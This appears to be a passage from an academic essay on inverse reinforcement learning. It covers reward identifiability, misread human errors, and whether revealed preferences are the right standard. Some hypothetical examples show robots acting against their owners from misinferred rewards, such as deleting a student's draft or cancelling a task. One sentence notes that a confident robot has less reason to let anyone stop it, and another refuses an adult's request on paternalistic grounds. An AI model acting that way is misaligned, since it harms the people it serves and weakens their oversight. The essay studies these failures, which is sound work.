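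A robot that could freely choose the environments in which it observes a person would need surprisingly few of them to infer what the person wants. Amin and Singh give an algorithm for which the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the states adds a roughly fixed number of environments. But their most powerful learner can place the person in any environment. A household robot can make only limited changes, such as moving a box, and can't change where the stairs lead.

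Both results also require the reward to stay the same across settings. A person who walks round the rug at home may walk straight across one in a hotel because she doesn't have to clean it. A robot that assumes she has one reward will then fit a reward that describes neither place, unless it has a feature for whose rug it is. Cao and colleagues also assume that the robot knows each person's discount factor. However, Rawat and Rust cite work by Yao and colleagues (2024) that recovers both rewards and discount factors by comparing experts with different planning horizons.

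Some wants may never show up in behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which two or three experts are enough, but it also has a negative result about variables that people's actions don't influence. Someone who can do nothing about the noise from a nearby road may behave the same way however much she minds it. This is unimportant for a robot with roughly her abilities, since it can't do anything about the noise either. It matters more for a machine that could get the road moved, because the machine would have power over things without having had any chance to learn from her behaviour how much she cares about them.

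### Starting from a reward that someone already knows

Economists usually deal with the problem by assuming they already know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. This removes one unknown per state, which is exactly the number that behaviour leaves undetermined. If the engineer in the example knows that walking from A to the goal is worth 0, the altered reward's +5 must be wrong, which rules out the deposit.

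Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If it is false, so is the estimated reward, and the error can't be detected from the data because the model still fits them perfectly. Suppose room A does have a deposit, perhaps because she has to take off her muddy boots there and enjoys putting on dry shoes afterwards. An engineer who sets the second leg to 0 will predict that she goes to A when the task ends there, but she will go to B.

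Anchors are most convincing when one option amounts to doing nothing, such as not buying a car. Even then, an anchor works only if doing nothing is worth the same in every state, or if the economist knows how its value varies. Not buying a car, for example, is worse for someone whose old car has just broken down than for someone whose car still runs.

A short list of features also restricts which rewards the robot can infer. The robot in the rug room could estimate $w$ because its designer had assumed that only steps and rug crossings count, and no deposit on a room can be written in those terms. A neural network that can give any reward to any state has no such restriction, so its reward can include deposits. People tend to overlook this drawback because flexible rewards fit the behaviour better. Adversarial IRL, the method of Fu and colleagues, restores some of the restriction by assuming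 that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. Cao and colleagues found Fu and colleagues' original condition for identifying the reward imprecise and supplied an exact one. Two states are linked if different actions can lead to them from the same state. When the outcome of every action is certain, the reward is identifiable if a chain of links connects all the states. In the example, A and B are linked because she can reach either from the start, but neither is linked to the start. The robot could therefore learn how she compares the two rooms, but not how she compares either room with the start.

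### Predictions that come out the same

A robot doesn't always need to know which reward is right. With no discounting, shaping changes a route's total reward by $h(\text{end})-h(\text{start})$, so it can't change which of two routes is better if they start and end in the same places. If building work reduces the reward for reaching A by 2, the route through A becomes worth −3 under both the true reward and the altered one, and B is better under both. Shaping is harmless here because the effect of the building work on the reward is known and the actions still lead where they did before.

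This helps explain why identifiability is less of a worry for Google Maps than its number of parameters might suggest. Its largest model gives every road link its own number, so the model could add an amount on one link and take it back on the next. But all the routes it compares for one journey have the same start and destination, so these amounts don't change how the routes rank, even for a journey that no driver in the data made. They might change the result if someone used the same numbers to decide which of two supermarkets a driver would rather visit.

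Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) have shown more generally that some predictions about changed conditions hold across all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Other predictions, about both behaviour and welfare, still depend on which reward the analyst assumes. Engineers therefore need to know which kind of prediction a robot's new task requires. A learned reward can usually be relied on when the penalty for a known step changes, but usually not when the change affects what an action leads to or where the task stops. Engineers most want a reward that carries over to changes of the second kind.

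### When the decision model is unknown too

All these replies assume that the robot knows how a person turns her wants into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens if the robot has to learn that as well. They describe a person by a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is her reward and $p$, the planner, is her decision model. A pair fits if $p(R)$, the policy the planner produces from the reward, is the policy the robot observed.

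Suppose she always goes through room A. She may be rational and prefer that route. She may be anti-rational, always doing what is worst by her own standards, and prefer the other one. Or she may go through A by reflex, whatever she wants, in which case her behaviour is consistent with any reward function. There are also many mixed cases, such as being rational about distances but anti-rational about rugs.

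Watching her in more places can't show whether she is rational or anti-rational, because maximising a reward and minimising its opposite lead to the same choices in every room that anyone could build. This makes the problem worse than hidden deposits. A robot that adopted the opposite reward and planned competently would work against her at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, some reward fits her behaviour and makes the robot's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

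Armstrong and Mindermann find that simplicity doesn't favour the right pair when they measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Their finding counters a natural response to the objection, which is that some of the possible explanations are absurdly contrived and the robot should prefer simple ones, as scientists do when choosing among the infinitely many curves that pass through any set of points.

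They argue that no pair that fits can be much simpler than the person's policy, because applying the planner to the reward must reproduce that policy. Some silly pairs come very close to this limit, since their programs need only the policy and a few extra lines. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs her policy. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each state and 0 to anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

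A sensible account of her is probably longer, because it has to specify how far she falls short of her goals in each situation, which can't be learned from her policy alone. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds when somebody argues with them. Each sensible account therefore reflects choices made by whoever is judging.

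They present this last step as a conjecture. The theorem also depends on the programming language, because anyone could invent a language in which the correct pair has the shortest name. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward take little space. The result about opposites is better supported, because it needs only a couple of those minus signs. Even if sensible accounts were short, simplicity would hardly distinguish between a person's reward and its opposite.

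Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that silly pairs of planner and reward still score well if the measure also counts how long the program takes to run. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes the examples above, but it allows a mixture that uses one silly method for half of the states and the other method for the rest.

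Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, ran into the same difficulty in practice. He told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that he had trained a neural network to learn both the planner and the reward from the behaviour of simulated people. Without extra assumptions, the network learned to reproduce the behaviour, but the reward it learned was close to arbitrary. A machine that pursued that reward earned about zero on average, the same as with a random reward. Results improved when he assumed that people were close to optimal, or when he gave the network the true rewards for half of the tasks and had it learn the planner from those.

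### Normative assumptions

Most people would immediately and rightly dismiss the anti-rational explanation, though nothing they had observed would rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and these judgements often agree. According to the theorem, neither observation nor simplicity can explain this agreement, so people must already share some normative assumptions.

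They illustrate the point with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, although he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and is going by the odds. Or perhaps she wants to attract Bob, believes from his confidence that he has the tens, and is calling to flatter him by letting him win. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but each gives her a good reason to call.

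We could learn more by watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but to interpret that hand we would again have to assume that she does roughly what serves her ends. Looking at how she decides might also help. If she reasons about the probabilities of the cards, she is after the money, and if she reasons about Bob's behaviour, she is after Bob. But somebody would have to work out what the parts of her reasoning refer to, which is hard with a computer program and much harder with a brain.

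The theorem undermines the hope that a machine could start with no assumptions about human rationality and learn human values from enough data. Somebody has to supply those assumptions, and if they are wrong, more observation of the same behaviour won't necessarily correct them. The theorem doesn't show that working IRL systems learn nonsense, because they all contain normative assumptions already. One is the Boltzmann formula, under which people choose better options more often, and that is enough to exclude the anti-rational person.

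### Keeping every reward that fits

A designer who doesn't trust a detailed decision model can make a weaker assumption. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only that each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return by at most a stated amount $\epsilon$. Their method begins by keeping every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, which is called the feasible set.

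In the rug example, the person took a two-step detour on eight trips in ten. If the penalty $w$ for crossing is above 2, her crossings on the other two trips waste an average of $0.2(w-2)$ steps per trip. If $w$ is below 2, her detours waste an average of $0.8(2-w)$. Suppose the robot's designer is confident that she wastes at most 0.4 steps per trip on average. Then $w$ must lie between 1.5 and 4. Somebody else in the house, who minds the rug just as much, crosses it on half of his trips. With the same limit, his behaviour puts $w$ between 1.2 and 2.8. Values from 1.5 to 2.8 fit both people, which is a narrower range than either person gives alone. The robot needs neither a value for $\beta$ nor a perfect demonstrator to find this range.

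Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the feasible set. They also give conditions under which the set approaches the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes near that policy, as long as their combined strengths cover enough of the task. They tested this in a simulated 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last. In the other, each knew a different single shortcut. They scored each learned reward by how far the truly best policy falls short when judged by it, so lower is better.

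| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more shortcut each time | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more shortcut each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different shortcut each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One different shortcut each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy hardly improves in the second version because most demonstrators walk past any given shortcut, and the method infers from this that they prefer walking. The feasible-set method doesn't assume that common behaviour is good.

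The score has a weakness, because a reward that gives everything the same number would get a perfect 0. Such a reward is always in the feasible set, so a robot can't decide what to do from the set alone. To choose a reward from the set, Kim and colleagues take the one that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of some policy they assume to be much worse, such as acting at random. Their experiment with a small language model is a better check. The learned reward ranked fully correct answers to arithmetic tasks above nearly correct ones 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. Each demonstrator could use only one of the five tools required. A constant reward would score 50 per cent, and maximum entropy averaged 32 per cent.

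The method also rules out the anti-rational person, because she falls as far short of her goals as possible and so exceeds any strict limit. But the limits are themselves normative assumptions, and they have to be true. If the real penalty for crossing the rug is 3.39, the man who crosses half the time wastes about 0.7 steps per trip, not 0.4, and the range from 1.5 to 2.8 excludes the true penalty. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that designers often won't know the limits. They suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking how well the resulting policy performs. For a household robot, that check would need some other way to tell whether the robot was doing what its owner wanted.

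## The objection that robots misread human error

A robot that infers a reward function from behaviour must make assumptions about how people make mistakes, because behaviour alone doesn't show both what someone wants and how well they pursue it. Critics object that the usual assumptions are wrong. People forget things, put them off and act on false beliefs, and a robot that doesn't allow for this will conclude that they wanted the results. It may then work towards those results, and as it becomes more confident about what people want, it has less reason to let anyone stop it.

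### The wrong amount of randomness

The robot in the rug room estimated the penalty $w$ for a crossing from eight detours and two crossings, on the assumption that the person's rationality parameter $\beta$ was 1. For other values of $\beta$, the same ten trips give

$$w=2+\frac{\ln 4}{\beta}$$

| Assumed $\beta$ | Inferred $w$ | Robot's choice at a three-step detour | Robot's choice at a four-step detour | Predicted chance that she takes a four-step detour |
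|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.77 | goes around | goes around | 60% |
| 1 | 3.39 | goes around | crosses | 35% |
| 2 | 2.69 | crosses | crosses | 7% |

With $\beta=0.5$, the robot models her as choosing rather carelessly. Because she still goes around the rug eight times in ten, it infers that she minds crossing it a lot. With $\beta=2$, it models her as choosing carefully, so her two crossings suggest that the decision was close.

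An error in $\beta$ can be harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a person who is more random than the robot assumes looks like someone with the same reward on a smaller scale. If the robot learned the penalties for both a step and a crossing, both would be wrong by the same factor and it would still choose the right routes. In the rug example, the penalty for a step is fixed at 1, so the error distorts the trade-off the robot infers between steps and rugs.

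To learn both penalties, the robot has to watch how she responds to detours of different lengths. For example, the last column of the table shows that $\beta=2$ can't be right if she takes a four-step detour on about 60 per cent of trips. But this works only if her mistakes are random in the way the Boltzmann formula assumes.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has closed. A robot that assumes she knew it was closed has to find another reason for the trip, such as a liking for walks. In another of their examples, software that infers a person's goals from her key presses might conclude that she intends to keep resetting her passwords, when she actually keeps forgetting them. The Boltzmann formula makes this worse, because it treats anything a person does consistently as something she strongly prefers.

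Limited attention can cause the same problem. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers who don't notice everything on the road. If a driver goes over a patch of ice, an IRL model that assumes full attention may explain this by assigning her a reward for it. The researchers allowed for such a reward when they fitted an IRL model to computer-generated driving.

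Steinhardt and Evans described an invented procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task. Doing the work has a penalty of 1, and finishing brings a reward that the robot must infer. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, since waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller, but Alice waits until the last possible day.

Many people behave like this because they give too much weight to the present. Suppose the reward is 6 and comes three days after the work, and Alice divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1+d$, a form of hyperbolic discounting. Working today is worth $-1+6/4=0.5$ to her. Working tomorrow looks better, at $-1/2+6/5=0.7$, so she waits. The next day she faces the same comparison and waits again. On the last day the alternative is to get nothing, so she does the work.

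In Steinhardt and Evans's calculation, an IRL model that allowed only for random errors assigned a very high probability after six days to Alice not caring about the task. When she finished it, the model treated the whole episode as random, and the probability returned roughly to its starting value. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring. An assistant using the simpler model might have cancelled the task on day seven.

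Adding a bias to the decision model helps only if it is the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A robot that instead attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

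### Long plans and short records

Someone may also spend months doing things she doesn't enjoy. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she likes boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but it scores lower if it gets some detail of her plan wrong and misses two days. Training a model to predict behaviour can therefore favour the wrong reward. The error shows when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the robot will predict that she ignores it and carries on working.

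One could reply that the way she works would reveal the goal, so the correct model would predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable but give a precedent against it. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet the language models that predicted the next word best mostly did not use that structure.

Short records make plans even harder to recognise. Internet services have many brief observations of different people and far fewer long records of one person. If brief records show some people studying and others relaxing, those people may want different things, or they may be at different stages of the same plan. Long online records have gaps too, and may show a student reading course notes most days but not the exam or internship the reading led to. A household robot would be better placed, since it could watch the same people for years,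 but it would see only what they do at home.

A robot can mistake a habit for a preference however much behaviour it observes. Bob, a long-term smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's essay, would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. A reward function that assigns value to cigarettes predicts his behaviour accurately in a wide range of situations, so standard IRL would select it, and a robot that used it might offer him cigarettes. People recognise addiction partly from their own experience, which is hard to turn into a formula.

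### Options the person didn't have

A robot can misread a person's choice because it is wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. If the robot assumes that she also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it, it will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

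They tested such errors entirely in simulation, on four grids with patches of lava. The simulated person demonstrated the best route among those open to her, and the robot inferred her reward while assuming she had a different list of routes to choose from. Regret is how much true reward the robot lost by planning with this inference instead of one based on the correct list. It can be negative, because a wrong list sometimes happens to bring the robot's inference closer to her true reward.

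| Was the best route open to the person? | Robot's list of her options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Adds some | 0.228 |
| No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.059 |

The most harmful combination is in the last row, where the robot assumes the person had a good option she didn't have and overlooks a bad one she rejected. Her choice can then be the worst on the robot's list, and the robot infers the opposite of what she wants.

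This could happen in the rug room. Suppose a chair blocks the six-step detour, so the person can take either four steps across one rug or four steps across two. She crosses one rug on all ten trips. If the robot hasn't detected the chair and its list of routes omits the one across two rugs, she seems to cross a rug every time when she could have gone around. The more negative $w$ is, the better it fits her choices, so she seems to love walking on rugs. If the robot adds the two-rug route to its list, the best-fitting $w$ becomes 1. That has the right sign but is still too low, because the robot still treats the detour as open.

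Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err on the side of a long list of options. Their figures give only a rough idea of how much this would help. Each average comes from 24 trials, and the median regret was zero in every row. The high average in the last row came from a few trials with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. The researchers also chose most of the lists at random. When they ran one further test with a more plausible human error, in which the person considers only routes that end at the goal, the regret was 0.666.

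### How much a small error matters

No decision model will be perfect, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a discouraging result and an encouraging one. They measured a model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which compares two sets of choice probabilities and is zero if they are identical.

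The discouraging result applies to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a dial. For any set of demonstrations and any divergence above zero, however small, there is a possible person whose choice probabilities stay within that divergence of the model in every situation, but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

Suppose a robot sees someone turn a dial to its maximum and infers that she likes high settings. She might instead like low settings but have an odd attraction to a tiny range at the very top. If that range is narrow enough, she almost never chooses it, and a model that leaves it out predicts her behaviour almost perfectly. But the robot happened to see one of the rare choices that the model gets wrong. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's oddities would have to affect exactly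 the actions the robot observed.

The encouraging result needs the true reward to be identifiable and the choice probabilities, both real and assumed, to be strongly log-concave in the reward's weights $\theta$. Roughly, if raising a weight makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Under these conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

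Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one. The right-hand side compares the person's real policy $\pi^*$ with the policy $\tilde\pi$ that the robot's model predicts for the true reward, averaged over the states she visits. The constant $c$ is larger when the log choice probabilities curve more sharply as the weights change. The squared error in the inferred reward is therefore at most proportional to the error in the model.

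The rug example satisfies the condition if $w$ must lie between 0 and 5. Suppose the person has $\beta=0.5$ and $w=4.77$, but the robot assumes $\beta=1$. With the true $w$, the robot's model would predict detours on 94 per cent of trips instead of 80, a divergence of about 0.115. The constant $c$ is about 0.037, so the squared error is at most 6.2 and the error at most 2.5. The actual error is 1.4, so the guarantee holds, but it allows an error of half the possible range. Halving the divergence would lower the limit on the error by only about 30 per cent.

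Even natural behaviour can break the condition. Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They then measured the errors in experiments, mostly with simulated people. In small grids with lava, some simulated people underestimated their chance of slipping and others cared too little about the future. In a moon-landing game, some misjudged the power of the lander's engines and others hadn't finished learning to fly. In all these tests, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

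In one experiment, ten real people played the moon-landing game, and the robot had to infer where the landing pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate the pooled recordings. They then gave the robot a series of decision models, starting with a nearly perfect pilot and mixing in increasing amounts of the policy trained on human play. The robot inferred the pad's position more accurately as that policy's share rose.

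This is useful evidence, but the experiment made improvement easy. The researchers already had the correct answer, and each better model was a step directly towards it. A designer who replaces the Boltzmann formula with a theory of procrastination cannot be sure of getting closer to the correct answer, as the student with the late paper shows. Pooling data from ten people may also have hidden differences between them, and the unknown reward was a single number.

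### Learning the errors instead of assuming them

Hong and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that a robot can sometimes infer more from an irrational person than from a perfect expert if it knows her type of irrationality. In the rug room, too, the robot could estimate a value for $w$ only because the person sometimes crossed the rug.

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn people's errors from data. They simulated twelve kinds of people. One planned perfectly, two were hyperbolic discounters, one looked only a short way ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead and one was underconfident. The other six were versions of these with Boltzmann noise added. The simulated people moved around grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares, and a neural network learned how they turned rewards into actions.

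The method assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That isn't enough by itself, so the researchers tried two further assumptions. In one version, the robot was given the true rewards for 7,000 tasks, learned from them how the person planned, and inferred the rewards for 1,000 others. In the other, it was given none of the true rewards. It started by assuming that the person planned perfectly, then adjusted its estimates of her planning and her rewards together.

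The researchers scored each method by the reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to assume perfect planning or Boltzmann-rationality, and also tried an exact planning calculation that modelled a perfect planner.

| Simulated person | Assume perfect planning | Assume Boltzmann | Learn, some rewards known | Learn, no rewards known | Exact calculation |
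|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Hyperbolic discounter who doesn't foresee temptation | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| The same discounter with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the errors gained 7 to 10 percentage points over the Boltzmann assumption. But the neural network planned only approximately, and with the perfect planner this lost about as much as learning had gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss far exceeded the benefit. The averages favour learning more than that conclusion suggests, because the exact calculation failed badly with most of the noisy people. Whether the network or the exact calculation is the better choice depends on how noisy real people are, which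 we can't learn from these simulations.

The version with the best average also needs thousands of tasks for which somebody already knows what the person wanted, and no household robot is likely to have them. The method works only if people's biases stay the same from task to task, and Shah and colleagues admit that they probably don't. For example, someone who plans her route across the living room well may still put off her tax return.

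### People who are still learning

How often a person makes mistakes may also change over the period the robot observes. Somebody who has just moved into the flat may cross the rug on five of her first ten trips, because she hasn't found the best way around it, and on only two of the next ten. A robot that treats all twenty trips alike infers a $w$ of 2.62 and crosses the rug when the detour is three steps. If it used only the later trips, it would infer 3.39 and go around.

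Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, studied this problem with simulated people and found that a learner can reveal more about her preferences than someone whose habits are settled. In their simplest example, a person has two actions, one that usually produces an apple and one that usually produces a banana. If the outcome is instead completely random, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so her choices reveal nothing about her tastes. A learner who doesn't yet know this will repeat an action that brought the fruit she likes and switch after one that didn't.

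Watching someone learn can even reveal hidden deposits that don't affect her behaviour once it has settled. The first time she enters room A and loses 5, she doesn't yet know that she will get it back, so she may avoid the room on her next trip. Giles and Chan tested four rewards that all produced the same settled behaviour. After 500 demonstrations from a learner whose choices weren't too noisy, the robot was nearly certain which reward was correct, whereas a settled demonstrator gave it no information about this.

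These gains depend on the robot modelling the person as a learner. In a five-by-five grid with 25 possible rewards, the robot began by giving each a probability of 4 per cent. When it assumed the person had stopped learning, the probability it gave the true reward was barely above 4 per cent after 181 demonstrations. When it modelled her as learning but had one detail of her learning rule wrong, it usually did much better. For one typical learner, it gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent for most of the wrong values the researchers tried for that detail.

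The mismatch did the most harm in the earliest demonstrations. Giles and Chan take this as a reason to let people practise before a robot starts recording them. That is easy in a laboratory, but a household robot would need to recognise when its owner is doing something new to her.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically what a robot can be sure of learning from such a person. It reports no experiments with real or simulated people. One kind of learner it considers is "no-regret", meaning that her average shortfall from the best she could have done shrinks to zero. A robot can learn which action she likes best by assuming that she prefers whatever she did last, but it can't count on learning anything more. For example, someone who always watches thrillers has no regret whether she dislikes every other kind of film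 or likes all kinds equally.

The other kind of learner keeps making Boltzmann-rational choices while her estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The robot can count how often she takes each action and infer the rewards from those frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved limits on this method's total error. If she learns fast enough and keeps trying every option reasonably often, the robot's average error shrinks to zero. In the flat, the newcomer's early crossings would soon have very little effect on the robot's estimate. If she settled into taking the detour on eight trips in ten, that estimate would be about 3.37 after a thousand trips.

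The method requires the robot to know $\beta$, and the limits weaken when the person rarely takes some actions. The researchers could only conjecture similar guarantees for how well the robot would predict her choices or identify her favourite. They also assume that she has a fixed reward which she gradually discovers. If watching thrillers gives her a taste for them, there is no fixed reward for her or the robot to find.

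## The objection that behaviour is the wrong standard

Some critics argue that a robot could watch its owner in every possible situation, never misread her, and still not know what it ought to do. It would know her revealed preferences, meaning what an observer takes her to want because of what she chose. But people can choose badly, so Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that nobody can work out what a machine ought to do just by studying what people do. More varied data and a better decision model help a robot infer what people want, but they don't answer this objection.

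### How people drive and how they want to be driven

The objection is easiest to test on a modest question, whether a self-driving car should drive like its owner. Engineers who use IRL to personalise cars have usually assumed that it should. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* with 15 students in a driving simulator that had a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals.

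In the first session, each participant drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slow car. They later returned and rode as passengers through six of these tasks, which the researchers had combined into four. They rode through each task in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. None of the participants knew that one of the styles was their own. To keep them from recognising it, the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out swerves caused by the simulator's oversensitive steering.

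The researchers scored how defensive each driving style was, using features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed of turns. On average, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task.

On each task, between 80 and 93 per cent of participants preferred the driving style they believed was closest to their own, and the correlation between preferred and believed style was 0.86. But between 46 and 67 per cent failed to identify their own style, and the correlation between believed and actual style was only 0.40. A car that had learned from these people's driving would have given some of them a ride they liked less than another on offer, even if it had inferred their rewards as drivers perfectly.

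The p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The effect was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one of the others, several participants had driven more defensively than the defensive car, and participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. The statistical test also treated each person's choices on different tasks as independent, which they probably weren't. Twelve of the 15 students were aged 18 to 24. They had only four styles to choose from, and the simulator didn't move, so they couldn't feel the car brake. The correlation of 0.86 also has another possible explanation. Participants rated how much they liked a ride and how similar it was to their own driving in the same interview, and some may have assumed that a ride they liked must be like their own driving.

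Newer studies mostly find the same preference for caution. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, used a simulator with a real car cabin on a moving platform. Fourteen people drove it, then adjusted the settings of an automated car until they were comfortable. They settled on automated driving that was slower and smoother than their own, kept closer to the middle of the lane and left larger gaps. All of them drove before they rode, and the paper reports no significance tests. Some of the difference may also come from the automation, since lane position doesn't appear among the settings participants could change.

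Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025), in *From Manual to Automated Driving*, studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car in front. Drivers generally wanted it to leave a larger gap than they left when driving manually, though this depended on their driving style. In the simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic over a copy of their own style, but some preferred the copy.

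Other evidence points the opposite way. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) cites nine earlier works for the view that drivers tend to prefer a style like their own. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, participants found two human-like styles more comfortable and natural than a less human-like controller, and the defensive style the more comfortable of the two. Perhaps people want a car to drive like a person who is calmer than they are.

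Researchers at Florida Atlantic University surveyed 352 people about how they drove and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. Most wanted the car to drive less aggressively than they did, according to the university's press release, *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (Galoustian, 2021). Those who at least somewhat trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car that drove as they did.

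These answers are self-reports, so they compare the car people want with the way they believe they drive. They don't quite fit the simulator experiment, in which people preferred the style they believed was their own. If trust accounts for part of the difference, people may want a less cautious car once they are used to riding in one, so the car would have to keep learning.

So far, this is largely an objection to watching the wrong behaviour. Driving and being driven are different activities, but a passenger who turns down the speed also reveals a preference, and a car could run IRL on the settings passengers choose. Household robots would need the same care, because someone who rushes her own washing-up may still want the robot to do it properly.

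### Harmful choices and low expectations

Gabriel raises three problems that remain even if the robot watches the right behaviour. The first is that people sometimes prefer things that harm them. A robot with a better model of how people make decisions could discount some of these preferences as mistakes, such as those that come from ignorance or addiction. But some people know the risks of smoking and still prefer to smoke, and the robot would be right to infer that preference.

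People also have preferences about how others live. A father may want the household robot to keep his adult daughter's boyfriend out of the house, and some people want to see others fail. In such cases, inferring the preference more accurately makes the robot more harmful.

Finally, people adapt what they want to what they can get. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have had few opportunities can become reconciled to deprivation. A woman who has served her family first all her life and eaten what was left may now really prefer to do so, and a robot that learned from her behaviour would go on serving her last.

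Revealed preferences also say little about situations that people rarely face, such as emergencies, where a robot's choice may matter most.

Gabriel compares six things that a machine could follow, and does not assume that behaviour is the obvious choice. Suppose a man who is trying to give up smoking tells his robot on Monday to get rid of the cigarettes, but by Thursday evening he is searching the kitchen for a packet.

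| What the robot follows | What it might do |
|---|---|
| His instructions | Throw out every cigarette in the flat, including his flatmate's |
| His intentions | Throw out only his own |
| His revealed preferences | Buy a new packet, because he has smoked every evening for years |
| His informed preferences | Do what he would want if he knew the facts and reasoned well |
| His interests | Refuse to buy cigarettes, because they are bad for him |
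| Moral values | Weigh his health, his right to decide for himself and his flatmate's claim to clean air |

A standard based on informed preferences removes mistakes, but Gabriel points out that a well-informed person who reasons well can still want to harm himself or somebody else. A standard based on interests deals with self-harm, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do when interests conflict. Stealing may be in someone's interest even though he isn't entitled to do it. Gabriel therefore favours moral principles, partly because they can combine the other standards. One example is John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others.

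A defender of revealed preferences can reply that the alternatives give more power to whoever builds the robot. A robot that refuses to buy cigarettes for an adult is overruling him, and a manufacturer that decides which of its customers' choices to respect will sometimes get it wrong. This is a serious reply, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do when a man who has asked it to help him quit smoking is looking for a cigarette. Asking for help and looking for a cigarette are both behaviour, and his behaviour alone doesn't determine which should count for more.

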